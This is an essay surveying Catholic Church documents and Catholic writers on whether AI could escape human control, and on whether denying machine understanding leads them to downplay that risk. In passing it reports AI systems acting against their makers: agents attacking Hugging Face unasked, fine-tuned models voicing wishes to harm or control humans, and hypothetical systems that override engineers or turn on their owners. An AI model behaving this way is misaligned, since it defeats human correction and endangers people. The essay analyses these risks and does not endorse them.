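The commission also fears a "hyperconnected" world, in which economic, political, social and military events speed up until nobody can govern them. This could happen even if every machine worked as intended. If two armies used AI to interpret each other's movements, for example, each system might respond correctly to the other's last action, and the armies could be at war before either government had met to discuss it.

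The Church warned that technology could get out of hand long before it addressed AI. The commission quotes John Paul II, who wrote that humanity seems to be under threat from what it produces, and Francis, who wrote that we stand "naked and exposed" before our own growing power. In the commission's summary, Francis holds that we lack an ethic, a culture and a spirituality that would set limits and teach us self-control.

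"Control" can mean two things in these texts. An engineer controls a machine if it does what she intends, and a society controls itself if it can decline to use a power it has. The hospital that stopped training doctors lacked the second kind. A society with excellent self-control might still build a machine that pursued the wrong goal, though it would probably test the machine longer first.

The commission also sees a lack of self-control in the race towards AGI, which it says people sometimes pursue without due caution. It describes a kind of knowledge that has no body, no ties to other people and no moral sense, and it calls knowledge cut off from bodily life and relationships a threat to humanity's true good. Here the commission is more worried because of what a machine lacks. According to Mares (2026), the commission also warns that people who put total trust in a "world ruled by machines"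 risk replacing the living God with a "virtual God". The two departments had said something similar about idolatry.

### *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026)

Leo XIV's encyclical has the most authority of the three documents. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the conditions of factory workers during the Industrial Revolution.

In paragraphs 98 and 99, Leo says that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built" and that they don't understand what they produce. If he is right on both points, the engineers don't fully understand what the system is doing, much as a gardener can't say why each leaf on a rose grew where it did, and the system doesn't understand it at all. The system's lack of understanding would remove one possible safeguard, because we couldn't rely on it to notice that something had gone wrong and to care about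 it.

#### Accountability, pace and alignment

In paragraphs 104 to 107, Leo calls for accountability and a slower pace of development, and expresses doubts about "alignment" when only a few people decide what to align AI with.

That doubt is about whose values an AI system should follow. Suppose six executives write the principles for a model that a billion people use to learn about politics, and the model follows those principles perfectly. Engineers would call the training a success, but Leo's objection would still apply. It might even be stronger, because the more reliably the model followed their principles, the more influence the executives would have.

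Whether a system will follow anyone's values at all is a separate problem from who should choose those values. Even if a parliament that represented everybody chose the principles, a model trained on them might not learn them. And a training method that worked would not give anyone the right to decide for the rest of us.

#### Disarming AI

In paragraph 110, Leo says that AI needs to be "disarmed". In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) says he chose such a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He means that AI needs to be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". An instrument needs someone to use it, so this demand is aimed mainly at the people who would use AI to dominate or exclude others.

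He compares AI with nuclear power, which he says must serve everyone and be subject to moral judgement and public control. The comparison works well for arms races and the concentration of power in a few hands, but less well for AI agents that act unasked. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it, so public control of nuclear weapons mostly means controlling the people who have them. Controlling the companies that own AI agents would also be necessary, but it may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

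Leo devotes part of the encyclical's fifth chapter to weapons. In his address he goes further than his talk of instruments suggests, saying people have told him of increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He doesn't say whether this means that treaties and laws can't keep up with the weapons or that a commander can't direct or recall one after launching it. Only the second would be a loss of control over the machine itself.

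He also tells his listeners not to fear AI. He admits that the Church doesn't have technical answers, but says it can offer wisdom about human beings as free and intelligent persons with a conscience.

#### The pause debate

By September 2026, people were publicly debating whether to pause AI development. In *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, an article in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Wysocki (2026) notes that Leo had been talking about a pause long before that debate began.

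Pausing AI development and slowing it down are different requests, and the reasons for them can differ too. If AI is changing jobs faster than workers can retrain, slowing down helps even if every system does exactly what its makers want. Stopping work on a system until someone can show that it stays within its instructions makes sense only if there is a chance it won't. A Catholic can therefore support the encyclical's call for a slower pace without taking a view on whether machines will escape control. The extra time would also help researchers who worry about escape.

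### Are people or machines the problem?

In most of these passages, people hand control to machines, or a few companies and governments take it from everyone else. The two departments, for example, worry that a handful of powerful companies control the main uses of AI and could manipulate public opinion. The main exceptions are the departments' remarks on independent learning and existential risk, and the commission's remark about systems that manage their own objectives. These remarks are brief, and neither the departments nor the commission explain how a system might act against its makers' wishes.

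One reason for this emphasis is that the texts are largely about responsibility, which the Church ascribes only to human beings. The departments quote the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who said that it is unworthy of us to transfer responsibility to a machine. That is a good principle for deciding whom to blame, but a failure also has to be explained. After a plane crash, investigators look for a cracked bolt as well as a negligent mechanic, and finding the bolt doesn't transfer the mechanic's responsibility to it. Likewise, describing how an AI system went wrong, including what goal it had learned, doesn't excuse the people who trained it.

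Only some of these arguments depend on denying that machines understand. If machines did understand, the argument against autonomous weapons would lose its main premise, though the departments could still object that such weapons make war easier. The claim that only human beings can be responsible would need revising. The warning about independent learning would still hold, because it depends on how machines learn and not on whether they think. The story of the hospital would also still apply, since doctors can become as dependent on an adviser that understands as on one that doesn't.

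The denial may also have a less direct effect, because people who think of AI as only a tool will naturally look for danger in the people who use it. The departments call AI a tool just before they explain why malicious people are the more pressing concern. But they don't argue that a tool can't get out of control, or assume it in the safeguards they ask for. In paragraph 46 they say that algorithms that help people make decisions should be secure, transparent and robust enough to handle inconsistencies. A company that had trained a system without knowing its goal could meet every demand about fairness and accountability and still fail that one.

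## Do Catholic thinkers who deny AI understanding discount the risk?

Someone who believes that machines understand nothing might fear them less because of it, or fear them more. To find out which is true of Catholic writers, we can ask whether each one denies that AI understands, how seriously each takes loss of control, and whether the denial is a reason for the view about risk. A writer may hold both views without connecting them. One way to test for a connection is to ask whether the writer's argument about risk would still work if the writer came to believe that machines do understand.

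About a dozen texts are relevant to this question. Because they are only a selection, they show which combinations of views exist but not how common each one is. Thomists who dismiss the danger, for example, may never have written about it.

Several of the writers are academics. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and professor of moral philosophy who advises the Vatican on AI, published *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* in February 2026. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, wrote *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future* (2024). Michael Hanby, who teaches at the John Paul II Institute in Washington, wrote *The Artificial God* for Catholic World Report. Feser (2019), the Thomist who argued that intelligent androids would be capable of love, wrote a City Journal review of a book by the economist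 Gary Smith.

Others wrote for magazines with a wider readership. John DiIulio, a political scientist, wrote about AI in December 2025 for *Commonweal*, a magazine edited by lay Catholics. William Jones, who works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, wrote in May 2026 for *Compact*, a political magazine. He doesn't say whether he is Catholic. *AI Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing* (2025) appeared in *First Things*, a religious magazine that many Catholics write for, though it isn't a Catholic publication. Kritik Bakış's *The Catholic Artificial Intelligence Moment* (2025) is reprinted from the Catholic *Crisis Magazine*.

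These writers might hold that loss of control is impossible, that AI is dangerous only because people misuse it, that AI could escape our control without understanding anything, or that talk of escape distracts us from harms AI is already doing.

| Writer | Denies that AI understands? | View of loss of control | Is the denial a reason for that view? | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa, in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind* | Yes | Dismisses it | Yes | Impossible |
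| First Things | Yes | Dismisses a takeover, but expects disastrous malfunctions | Yes | Impossible, though misuse is dangerous |
| Feser | Yes | Doesn't discuss it, but says that machines will stay dumber than we are | Yes | Misuse |
| Benanti | Yes | Takes it very seriously | No | Needs no understanding |
| Mullins | Yes | Takes it very seriously | No | Needs no understanding |
| Green | Doesn't say | Takes it seriously | No | Mainly misuse in 2024, needs no understanding in 2026 |
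| Jones, in Compact | Doesn't say | Takes it very seriously | No | Needs no understanding |
| DiIulio, in Commonweal | Doesn't say | Takes it very seriously | No | Needs no understanding |
| Hanby, in Catholic World Report | Yes | Leaves it open | No, though it adds to his other worries | None of the four |
| The *Crisis* essay, in Kritik Bakış | Yes | Doesn't discuss it | No | None of the four |

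Seven of the ten deny that AI understands, and three of those seven use the denial to play down the idea that machines could outwit or overpower us.

### Denial as reassurance

*AI Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing* is the clearest example of the denial working as reassurance. The argument in First Things goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems follow David Hume's account of knowledge. Sensors or websites supply data, and software manipulates structures that it has built from the data.
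2. On this account general ideas are mere labels, so an AI system never gets beyond its data and symbols to the reality behind them. The symbols mean something only because somebody outside the system has given them a meaning.
3. People do perceive reality, and this allows them to form new theories and deal with situations they have never met.
4. AI will therefore never become conscious, replace humanity or "take over".

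This is close to the Thomist argument about universals, although the essay doesn't mention Aquinas or discuss the will. The most direct reassurance from Aquinas's principle would be that machines have no will and so can't want to dominate us, but neither Costa nor the writer in *First Things* makes this argument. Wang, whom Mullins set out to answer, comes closer, but argues from self-awareness and emotion.

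The last step assumes that only something that perceives reality could take control away from people. The essay doesn't defend this assumption, and much of what it says about other dangers counts against it. It warns that AI systems used for the power grid, the economy or military decisions might meet a situation they weren't programmed for and do something disastrous, or that the parts of a large system might interact in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose a program running a power grid misreads a storm, cuts off a region and then keeps overriding the engineers who try to reconnect it. People would have lost control of the grid, at least for a while, to a program that understood nothing. The essay's real dispute with people who fear loss of control is therefore about how likely a machine is to keep people from correcting it, and Hume's theory of knowledge doesn't help to answer that.

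The essay also argues from experience. Early telescope makers expected better glass and lenses to keep improving their instruments indefinitely. They didn't know that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, would set a limit. The essay suggests that AI may also face a limit nobody has noticed. That is possible, but the telescope example gives no reason to think the limit lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. The essay's evidence of AI's weakness includes chatbots that couldn't reliably tell whether a number was prime, but later models are much better at mathematics.

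It proposes keeping people involved in decisions because they can supply the connection to reality that machines lack. This is sensible advice whether or not machines understand anything, as long as people have time to intervene and can see what the machine is doing.

### Dumb machines and the people who trust them

In a review for City Journal, Feser uses the denial differently, to argue that the danger is not that machines might become smarter than we are, but that they will always be "infinitely dumber". A computer can search stories for the word "betrayal", but it has no concept of betrayal, so it will miss a story about a betrayal that never uses the word. For the same reason, Feser says, a computer can't tell a meaningful correlation from a coincidence. If it searches enough data, it may find that share prices in New York rise and fall with the temperature in an obscure Australian town.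 Anyone would dismiss that result, but a doctor might believe a program that linked a treatment with recovery, even though that link could also be a coincidence.

Feser's denial that computers have concepts gives him a reason to worry about people who trust computers too much. If computers had concepts, they could reject silly correlations themselves, and this danger would shrink.

Feser's denial that computers understand gives him much less reason to set aside the other danger, because "smarter" can mean either having concepts or being better at getting a result. A chess program has no concept of a queen, but it still beats opponents who do. Mind Matters (2019) quotes a blog post in which Feser compares an electronic computer to one built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. Apart from its designers' intentions, he says, such a computer is only sticks moving around, as stupidly as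 if somebody had thrown them down the stairs. Even if he is right about what the movements mean, a machine that understands nothing can still do harm, just as falling sticks can injure a person at the bottom of the stairs.

Feser wrote his review in 2019, before language models could run commands on a computer, and the book he was reviewing was mostly about statistics. In *The illusion of AI*, a 2024 post on his blog, he announced an essay called "The Illusion of Artificial Intelligence", so he apparently still denies that machines are intelligent. We can't infer from this what he thinks of AI agents that attack real organisations.

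One can think the danger of AI comes from people without drawing on Aquinas. In Commonweal, DiIulio mentions *AI Snake Oil*, a book in which two Princeton computer scientists argue that AI is not an existential risk and that we should worry about what people will do with it. This is much the same as the view that AI is a tool and we need only fear its users. So when a Catholic writer takes this position, we can't assume that a belief about the intellect led to it.

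### Fearing machines that understand nothing

Benanti denies that AI understands, but he still fears its risks. He considers it a grave error to confuse data processing with wisdom, which belongs to the soul, and says no algorithm can possess "the breath of life". He thinks a computer probably couldn't produce subjective experience by calculation. He also calls building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable", and he opposes developing superintelligence until there is enough oversight, a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and clear public consent.

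If Benanti came to believe that machines understand, he would probably have to rethink his claim that they must never have rights. He could keep his position on control, since it depends on whether anyone can show that a system is controllable. He fears that we could set up "a new, lifeless authority" by accident. His denial that machines understand makes this prospect worse, because people would be obeying something that had no idea what was good for them. He doesn't explain how a system without understanding might get out of control, as Mullins tried to do with his planet of snakes.

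A reader who commented on Benanti's essay agreed with most of it but worried that it could lead somebody to assume that a machine without a soul could never be creative enough to be dangerous. Even if people have souls and machines don't, the reader wrote, we don't know exactly what souls *do*. Benanti doesn't make this assumption, but the writer in *First Things* makes a similar one in saying that AI can't "think outside the box".

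The *Crisis* essay, in Kritik Bakış, warns Catholics against the same mistake. Its author is as sure as Benanti that AI has no soul and no true thought, but says that anyone who claims AI will never be able to do some task will probably be wrong. The essay never applies this to loss of control. It names materialism, the view that human beings are only matter, as the greatest danger AI poses to society.

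Green has changed his emphasis. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, he counts human survival among the basic values of natural law, which Aquinas based on human nature. He also fears that people will "all-too-predictably" direct AI towards evil. He says it is unclear whether slowing AI down or speeding it up would better help us survive, but he notes that the Church wants above all to protect mankind from self-destruction. He takes this as a firm stance in favour of caution.

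By May 2026 Green was also worried about the machines. In *'Emergent misalignment,' when AI goes rogue, is a key challenge*, the journalist Gina Christian interviewed him about research that Jan Betley and colleagues published in early 2025. The researchers had fine-tuned AI models for specific tasks, and some of the models then misbehaved in ways that went far beyond those tasks. Their outputs included, for example, a wish to harm or control humans and a suggestion to take a large dose of sleeping pills as a cure for boredom. Green called such behaviour "pretty dangerous". The worst case he could imagine was an autonomous weapon sent to attack the enemy that "turns around and blows you up". He said many problems with AI come from how people use it, but others come from how the technology itself operates.

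A month later, Green went further. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Catholic Expert Backs Anthropic's Call to Slow Advanced AI Development* quotes him as saying that AI able to program itself "could spiral out of control" and produce new versions of itself that aren't friendly. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. According to National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges 'Pause' or 'Slowdown' of AI Development After Leo's Encyclical*, the company wanted to give society and alignment research time to keep up. But Green thought the American government might have gone too far when it stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

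Green doesn't base any of these remarks on what machines understand. The weapon he describes would be just as deadly whether it attacked its owners because of a flaw in its training or because it had come to hate them.

### Two essays on disaster

DiIulio and Jones also leave machine understanding out of their arguments, though they want different things.

In Commonweal, DiIulio calls AI "an existential threat" and cites Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligent machines could kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. He was replying to the Catholic journalist Sohrab Ahmari, who had advised Catholics to work out carefully where AI does and doesn't belong. DiIulio thinks it is too late for that because nobody can now reliably control how AI spreads.

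Much of DiIulio's evidence concerns the electricity and water that data centres use, the jobs that AI may destroy, and chatbots that harm children. These are serious problems, but preventing a machine from killing everyone by accident requires a different remedy. He advises people to live without AI as far as possible, which might protect their minds and habits but wouldn't stop a laboratory from building a dangerous system.

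Jones, in Compact, wants the Church to help make superintelligence taboo, as it did with human cloning. Around the turn of the millennium, Vatican documents, national laws and international statements together turned people against cloning, and he says the taboo has largely held for twenty years. The comparison is encouraging, but companies can sell each more capable AI model, while cloning a person was never likely to make much money. It is also harder to tell whether a model has become superintelligent than whether somebody has cloned a baby.

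A third writer, in the National Catholic Reporter, describes being anxious about AI as a Catholic and finding comfort in *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. The essay quotes the same line Green used about protecting mankind from self-destruction. The line suits a discussion of AI risk because climate change, too, threatens people without wanting or understanding anything.

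### Catholics who have signed statements

In September 2025 a group of scholars and technologists met at the Vatican and addressed an appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, to Pope Leo and other leaders. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* lists Benanti first among the appeal's drafters. According to Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, the group included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The appeal says that only human beings have moral and legal agency, and that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence before there is a scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

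Benanti's essay of February 2026 follows this appeal closely, in places almost word for word, so the two documents shouldn't count as separate evidence. But the appeal shows that people of different faiths can agree that machines aren't moral agents, and share a fear of losing control of them, without first agreeing about the soul.

FLI then organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Benanti among the signatories, as does Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Hardin also names two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Benanti is the only person on Hardin's short list with a Catholic role,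 but the full list is much longer and other Catholics may well have signed. Signing shows that someone takes the danger seriously but not why they do, and nothing in the statement depends on whether machines understand.

Another declaration, on AI and nuclear weapons, deals with decisions that people might hand over to machines. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* quotes a speaker at the signing saying that no autonomous system can be at the centre of decisions on which humanity's survival depends. A guest on the Catholic Futurist podcast said that if armies build AI into nuclear command, leaders may have less and less time to decide, while the system recommends one escalation after another and nobody knows what is happening on the ground. The guest saw this as part of a wider trend towards "human loss of control". The leaders would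 still give the orders, but they would have little chance to do anything except agree.

FLI's influence on this evidence is a reason for caution. FLI published Green's 2024 essay, employs Jones, organised the statement that Benanti signed, and gives money to the publisher of *Transformer*, where Benanti's essay appeared. These ties don't make their views insincere. But FLI looks for religious leaders who share its worries, which makes Catholics who share them easier to find than those who don't.

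### Present harms

None of the ten writers in the table calls talk of escape a distraction, but two other essays come close. Catholic World Report's *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026) is less concerned with an "AI invasion" than with how inhumanly people already treat one another, especially in bureaucracies. Its author allows that we could restrict AI if we chose to, as with nuclear bombs. First Things' *The Mediocrity of AI* predicts that AI will bring intellectual stagnation, because language models lack curiosity and wonder. It calls this danger less dramatic than a tyranny of machines, "and therefore more likely".

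That inference is weak. Dramatic films about the tyranny of machines don't make it any more or less probable. Stagnation may well be more likely, but a less likely danger can deserve more attention if it would be far worse or irreversible. The two could also occur together, as in the hospital that stopped training its doctors.

Some writers see different AI risks as connected. Jones fears that superintelligence would take the place of human agency, and he treats autonomous weapons and chatbots that push people towards suicide as early examples of this. Future of Being Human's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) compares an international report on AI safety with the Vatican's note of the same month. It says the report is about external threats and the note is about internal crises such as the erosion of truth, and argues that each kind makes the other worse.

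Hanby is the hardest to classify. He quotes Aquinas's remark that to understand is to read what is inside a thing, and he thinks that AI separates "intelligence" from intellect in this sense. The limits of AI don't reassure him, though he knows they reassure some people. One reason is that he takes no comfort in surrendering human agency to "something dumber than us". He expects AI to finish our thoughts for us until we can no longer think them ourselves, and says that the threat doesn't ultimately depend on what AI can or can't do.

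This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a mediocre machine must be harmless. But the threat Green describes does depend on what AI can do, since only a fairly capable system could design its own successor. Hanby's argument gives no reason to think that threat more or less likely. He calls himself agnostic about the future, and *The Artificial God* neither predicts that machines will escape nor rules it out.

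### Other reasons for saying little about loss of control

Catholic writing on AI covers loss of control much less than work, weapons and truth. Jones said in May 2026 that the Holy See had so far put little emphasis on catastrophic risks. The belief that machines understand nothing could be one cause, but there are several others.

Catholic social teaching, the Church's thought about justice in society, began as a response to factories. Catholic Outlook's *Almost a Blasphemy* observes that recent Vatican texts on AI continue this tradition and focus especially on how power is distributed. Leo XIV gave the defence of "human dignity, justice and labour" as a reason for choosing his name. Someone trained in this tradition will first ask who owns a machine and what happens to the workers. Those were the right questions about a power loom, which could ruin a weaver but could not acquire a goal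 its owner hadn't intended.

Catholics have also inherited Francis's criticism of what he called the *technocratic paradigm*. According to Comment's summary, Green describes it as a worldview that reduces people and the created world to raw material and data. Like Mullins's remedy, this criticism draws attention to the attitudes of the people who build AI, and so away from AI goals that nobody intended.

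Vatican officials have their own reasons to be careful. Jones points out that superintelligence is a contested idea, and that the Vatican won't want later developments to contradict what it says. Gardels, who attended a Vatican seminar on AI in 2025, says that most participants were trying not to look like Luddites, and that they rejected both "techno-utopia" and "techno-apocalypse".

Many Thomists are working on questions other than AI risk. The Dominican James Brent, for example, has recorded a talk on whether AI has real intelligence and whether it is a person. A philosopher can study these questions without forming an opinion about whether AI agents will resist being switched off.

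If denying that AI understands were the main cause of the silence about loss of control, we would expect the writers who insist on that denial to say the least about the risk. Benanti and Mullins insist on it and discuss the risk at length. *AI Snake Oil* emphasises misuse without relying on a Catholic account of the intellect. This is only modest evidence, because there are so few writers and FLI influences which ones are easy to find. Still, it suggests that the traditional concern with labour and power explains more of the silence than the theory of the intellect does.

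### After the summer of 2026

Nearly all these texts appeared before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so we can't tell from them whether it changed anybody's mind. Green had already moved towards taking the machines themselves more seriously by May, after research on misalignment.

Benanti and Mullins could add the attack to their evidence without changing their views on the intellect. Feser could still say that the agents' messages meant nothing to the agents, but he would need to say more about what such machines can do than that they are dumb. The writer in *First Things* has the most to explain, having said that AI can't deal with unexpected situations. Replying that the agents only copied human tricks might save the essay's claim about knowledge, but it would not justify the essay's reassurance about the risk.
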